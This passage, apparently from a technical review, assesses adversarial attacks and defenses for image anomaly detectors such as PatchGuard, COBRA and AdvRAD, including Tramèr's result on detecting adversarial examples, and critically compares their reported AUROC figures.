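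The attack is also open to doubt. Flatscher and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change, so an intruder who could alter all 51 features could replace the sample with a normal reading, and no attempt should fail. More than a fifth did fail against the ordinary detector. Athalye and colleagues listed this as a symptom, and here it suggests that the search got stuck. The attack used in training may also have been too weak. Its step size was 0.0000007, so a thousand steps would move a feature by at most 0.0007, while the changes that evaded the ordinary detector averaged about 0.09 per feature, if spread evenly over all 51. The study is therefore weak evidence either way about what stronger training would do.

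### Image detectors before and after adversarial training

In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on photographs. Their main data set, MVTec AD, has over 5,000 pictures of fifteen kinds of object and surface, such as screws and carpet, with defects only in the test images. They attacked leading detectors with 1,000 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, then adapted six of the detectors to adversarial training and attacked those six again. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

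| Detector | Clean, original | Attacked, original | Clean, adversarially trained | Attacked, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1 | 3.9 | 92.3 | 14.3 |
| ReContrast | 99.5 | 0.0 | 93.8 | 5.1 |
| SimpleNet | 99.6 | 2.3 | 91.1 | 18.1 |
| GeneralAD | 99.2 | 13.7 | 84.6 | 24.7 |
| DRAEM | 98.0 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 19.2 |
| GLASS | 99.9 | 6.7 | 84.2 | 26.7 |

This attack pushes AUROC towards 0 because, as in the sensor example, it reverses the order of most pairs. Random noise would scramble the scores and push AUROC only towards 50. The operator can't correct for the attack by reversing the scores, since that would misjudge unattacked images.

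Adversarial training raised the six detectors' AUROC under attack by 5 to 20 points and lowered their clean AUROC by 6 to 16 points. Under attack, all six still scored well below 50, the AUROC of a detector that gives every image the same score, so the gains brought no useful protection. These figures are for an attacker who can alter normal images as well as defective ones. An attacker who can only disguise defects would lower AUROC by the same amount or less.

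In these tests, "adversarial training" also refers to several different procedures. PatchCore uses a separate network to compute image features, then compares those of a new image with stored features of normal images. Nafez and colleagues replaced that network with an adversarially trained one. Adding features of attacked normal images to the store brought no improvement. For GLASS, which makes its own synthetic anomalies, they used both an adversarially trained feature network and attacked training examples.

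Cao, Lin and Chen (2024) found much the same in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*. They adversarially trained two detectors, CFA and FastFlow, on normal photographs of three industrial products and attacked them at 2/255. Adversarial training raised CFA's AUROC under attack from 15.2 to 26.4 but lowered its AUROC without an attack from 94.3 to 88.4. It lowered FastFlow's AUROC under attack from 11.7 to 4.9, so training on normal images alone made that detector easier to fool. Both groups were testing rivals of their own methods, so they had less reason to get the best results from them, but their results are what one would expect when the training data contain no anomalies.

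### Repairing the input

Some defenses use no anomalies and instead change how the detector reconstructs its input. Goodge and colleagues proposed one, the approximate projection autoencoder, in their 2020 study of an industrial test plant. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructs the input directly from the list of numbers its encoder produces, which an attacker can manipulate. Theirs first adjusts the list by gradient steps to improve the reconstruction, then computes a score. It also weights the features so that those with usually large errors do not dominate the score.

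The method did poorly on photographs, which it was not designed for. On MVTec AD, Cao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 64.7 on clean images and 29.9 under attack at 2/255. To check whether the adjustment loop was hiding the gradient, they used the kind of approximation that Athalye and colleagues had devised and got nearly the same result, 30.0. On CIFAR-10, with one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies, Mirzaei and colleagues measured 56.3 on clean images and 2.2 under attack. Neither test compares the same autoencoder with and without the repair, so how much the projection itself lowers clean performance remains unclear.

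DiffPure, a defense for classifiers, adds random noise to an image and has a diffusion model remove it, which also removes the attacker's perturbation. Cao and colleagues put this step in front of CFA and found that it removes defects too. No setting they tested removed the perturbation and kept the defect. With 5 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise steps, AUROC on MVTec AD was 93.2 on clean images and 22.7 on attacked ones. With 100 steps, the figures were 78.7 and 53.2, and with 300 steps, 63.0 and 49.6.

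Their own method, AdvRAD, makes use of this failure. It trains a diffusion model on normal images only, adds noise to the input x, and removes it in a single step:

$$x_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon,\qquad \tilde x=\frac{x_k-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}}$$

Here ε is the random noise (not the budget), ε_θ is the network's estimate of it, and ᾱ_k sets how much of the image remains after k steps. AdvRAD uses k = 100. The result x̃ looks like a normal image because the model was trained only on normal images. If the input shows a scratched piece of leather, the model removes the scratch along with the attacker's perturbation, so the detector no longer has to tell the two apart. It detects the scratch from the large difference between x and x̃.

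| Data set | Best clean AUROC among the rivals tested | AdvRAD, clean | AdvRAD, attacked at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 99.2 | 93.9 | 81.1 |
| VisA (circuit boards, foods and other objects) | 90.2 | 96.3 | 81.3 |
| BTAD (three industrial products) | 94.3 | 93.2 | 87.8 |

AdvRAD's clean AUROC is about five points lower on MVTec AD and one point lower on BTAD, but six points higher on VisA. These comparisons are between different detectors, so they do not isolate how much clean AUROC is lost by making a detector robust.

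AdvRAD draws fresh noise for every image, so a gradient computed from a single draw may mostly reflect that noise. To counter this, Cao and colleagues ran an adaptive attack that averages the gradient over 20 draws. It lowered the AUROC under attack from 81.3 to 73.9 on VisA, and from 63.3 to 46.2 on the images of candles. The attack clearly weakened AdvRAD, but far less than the same method had weakened the randomised classifier defences that Athalye and colleagues tested.

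The AdvRAD paper also tries to prove robustness by averaging the detector's score over many noisy copies of an image. With the heaviest noise tested, the certified AUROC for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.2 was 98.2 for metal grids, 91.7 for toothbrushes, 66.7 for wood and 12.4 for bottles. More noise permits larger guarantees but begins to hide the defects. The 0.2 limit is also small, since changing every value of a 256 × 256 colour image by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 change about 17 times as large. The theorem as stated is also flawed, because its conclusion about the average score rests on most noisy copies scoring above a threshold. This puts the median above the threshold, but a few very low scores can still pull the average below it.

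### Adversarial training with substitute anomalies

The other remedies add the missing anomalies and then train adversarially on both normal and anomalous examples. Outlier exposure uses unrelated images as the anomalies. RODEO, COBRA and PatchGuard, which come from overlapping groups of researchers, instead use anomalies tailored to the normal data.

COBRA, by Mirzaei and colleagues, distorts normal images and filters out results that still look normal. Its training loss builds on contrastive learning, which pulls two lightly altered versions of an image together in the network's internal representation and pushes all other images away. This also pushes normal images, such as those of two undamaged bottles, away from each other, which narrows the gap between undamaged and damaged ones. COBRA therefore puts extra weight on separating each image from its own distorted version. A new image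 gets a low anomaly score if its representation is close to that of any normal training image.

The choice of loss made a large difference on MVTec AD at 2/255. A plain two-class loss, which teaches the network to label images as normal or distorted, gave an AUROC of 62.6 on clean images and 40.4 under attack. Ordinary contrastive learning gave 76.4 and 58.7. COBRA's full loss, which includes the two-class loss, gave 89.1 and 75.1. Turning anomaly detection into a labelled two-class problem was therefore not enough to make adversarial training work well.

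PatchGuard distorts only a small rotated rectangle in the foreground of an image and records its position. Its vision transformer divides the image into 256 patches and computes each patch's representation from a weighted mixture of the others. PatchGuard learns to score every patch and averages the five highest scores to score the image. An extra term in the loss makes the transformer spread the weights in these mixtures more evenly over the patches.

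Nafez and colleagues also report results for PatchGuard without adversarial training, with everything else unchanged. The attacks use perturbations of up to 8/255, and BraTS2021 is a set of brain scans.

| Data set | Clean, ordinary training | Attacked, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 94.7 | 12.9 | 88.1 | 71.1 |
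| VisA | 93.9 | 16.3 | 88.5 | 74.3 |
| BTAD | 91.3 | 11.6 | 85.3 | 82.1 |
| BraTS2021 | 97.1 | 10.7 | 94.3 | 81.0 |

The best evidence that adversarial training can work for anomaly detectors comes from training on artificial anomalies. The artificial anomalies alone gave almost no protection, but adversarial training on them raised AUROC under attack by 58 to 71 points and lowered clean AUROC by 3 to 7 points. COBRA's clean AUROC fell by a similar amount, from an average of 90.7 over ten data sets without adversarial training to 84.1 with it. Its average under attack was 65.8.

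The headline figures for these methods are not directly comparable because the perturbation budgets differ. Nafez and colleagues also trained and tested PatchGuard at 2/255, the budget used to test the others on MVTec AD. Its AUROC was then 90.1 on clean images and 80.3 under attack, between those of COBRA (89.1 and 75.1) and AdvRAD (93.9 and 81.1). AdvRAD had the highest figures although it was trained without adversarial examples or artificial anomalies, so there is more than one way to deal with the missing data.

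### Dependence on the artificial anomalies

A detector that learns from artificial anomalies might resist attacks only on defects that resemble those anomalies. Mirzaei and colleagues varied the source of the anomalies and kept the rest of COBRA the same. On ImageNet, they treated one object class as normal and the others as anomalies.

| Source of the anomalies | MVTec AD, clean | MVTec AD, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
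|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 10.8 | 72.8 | 32.5 |
| Rotating the image | 61.4 | 12.9 | 82.7 | 58.2 |
| Pasting a piece of the image elsewhere | 86.2 | 70.8 | 67.5 | 43.4 |
| Generating new images (Dream-OOD) | 68.6 | 36.4 | 87.3 | 64.1 |
| COBRA's filtered distortions | 89.1 | 75.1 | 85.2 | 57.0 |

Rotating images was nearly useless on MVTec AD but worked well on ImageNet, while pasting patches did the opposite. A pasted patch looks somewhat like a scratch or a misplaced part. A rotated screw is still undamaged, so a detector trained to reject it learns little about damage. Generated images worked best on ImageNet, where the anomalies are whole objects of another kind.

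RODEO's results vary in a similar way. Nafez and colleagues tested it against attacks at 8/255. On MVTec AD, its AUROC was 61.5 on clean images and 4.9 under attack, compared with 85.7 and 61.0 on head scans and 89.1 and 64.7 on brain scans. The robustness of such detectors depends on a guess about the anomalies as well as on the threat model, so an operator who does not know what the real anomalies will look like cannot tell in advance which result to expect.

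Averages over a whole data set hide how poorly a detector can do on some categories. Under attack, COBRA's AUROC was 92.5 for zippers but 36.4 for screws, and PatchGuard's was 90.6 for toothbrushes but 43.2 for carpet. Both of the lower scores are worse than the 50 expected from random guessing.

The synthetic anomalies explain only part of PatchGuard's robustness. GLASS also generates synthetic anomalies, but adversarial training brought it to only 26.7 under attack on MVTec AD. When Nafez and colleagues used anomalies from GLASS's generator in PatchGuard, it reached 62.0. With PatchGuard's own anomalies but a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer, the figure was 27.6, although that version scored each patch without information from the others. Removing the term that spreads the transformer's weights lowered PatchGuard's score from 71.1 to 60.7. The theoretical argument for that term gives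 only an upper bound on the perturbation an attacker needs, whereas a robustness guarantee requires a lower bound, so the support for the term comes from the experiments.

### How hard the attackers tried

The attack sometimes improved the detector's results. COBRA's AUROC for carpet rose from 60.7 to 84.9 under attack, and PatchGuard's for capsules rose from 71.8 to 79.6. Since an attacker can always leave images unchanged, COBRA's true robust AUROC for carpet is at most 60.7. Correcting this category lowers COBRA's average on MVTec AD from 75.1 to 73.5, and the attack's weakness may have inflated scores in other categories undetected.

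Nafez and colleagues describe PatchGuard's attack as making defective patches look normal and normal patches look defective. On a defective image, making normal patches look defective helps the detector, because the image's score is the average of its five highest patch scores. Lowering the score of a defect such as a scratch achieves little if the attack raises the scores of the patches around it. If the detection figures come from this attack, they are too high. Nafez and colleagues write that PatchGuard also withstands an attack that leaves the normal patches alone, but they give no figures with that statement.

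Both groups also ran other attacks. AutoAttack lowered PatchGuard's AUROC on MVTec AD only from 71.1 to 70.8, and the most damaging of the other attacks lowered it to 69.2. AutoAttack had to be changed first because one of its loss functions requires at least three classes and a detector has two. Because such attacks were designed for classifiers, a high AUROC under them is weaker evidence of robustness than a low one would be of vulnerability.

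PatchGuard's test of an attack under another norm is also mild. The detector was trained on ℓ∞ examples at 8/255 and then attacked with ℓ2 changes of up to 128/255, or about 0.5, which lowered its AUROC on MVTec AD from 88.1 to 77.2. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 12. The detector therefore lost 11 points to changes about one twenty-fourth as long, and the test doesn't show how it would handle larger ℓ2 changes. Rotations, shifts and changes in lighting would be a more useful test, because they are likely to occur in images from a camera over a conveyor belt.

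All these attack results come from the papers that introduced AdvRAD, COBRA and PatchGuard. The tests used up to 1,000 attack steps and, for AdvRAD, an attack adapted to its randomness, but an outside team trying to break the detectors could well find them less robust.

### Detectors that guard another model

Some anomaly detectors protect a second model by rejecting unusual inputs before that model acts on them. The attacker then needs an input that fools the model and also passes the detector. How hard this is depends on whether the attacker knows that the detector exists. In *ROAST* (2026), the attacker does not. An attacker who does know can search for both properties at once, for example by maximising

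$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)-c\,A(x+\delta)$$

where L is the loss of the guarded model, A is the anomaly score, and c sets how much effort goes into staying unnoticed. Carlini and Wagner's attack on distillation balanced two aims in the same way. A test without such an attacker measures how often the detector notices attacks that make no attempt to hide from it.

Florian Tramèr gave a general reason for caution in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021). Suppose a classifier with a detector handles 90% of images correctly at a budget ε, meaning that it accepts and correctly labels the clean image, and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. Tramèr proved that one can turn this pair into a classifier that never rejects an input and has at least 90% robust accuracy at ε/2.

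The construction takes an input z that an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2, searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always finds such an image, because the clean image x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and therefore within ε of x. Since the detector accepted it, its label must be right.

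The search would take far too long on real images, so the theorem yields no practical classifier, but it does help in judging claims about detectors. If someone reported a detector that gave a CIFAR-10 classifier 90% robust accuracy at 16/255, the theorem would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the top RobustBench entry in April 2026 had 73.71%. The claim could be true, since the implied classifier may be impossibly slow, but the detector was more likely tested with too weak an attack. Tramèr found that the claims for most of the published detectors he reviewed implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art.

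His theorem concerns detectors that reject adversarial inputs to a classifier, so it does not limit a detector that looks for scratches on leather, where the anomaly is in the object and the attacker only tries to hide it.
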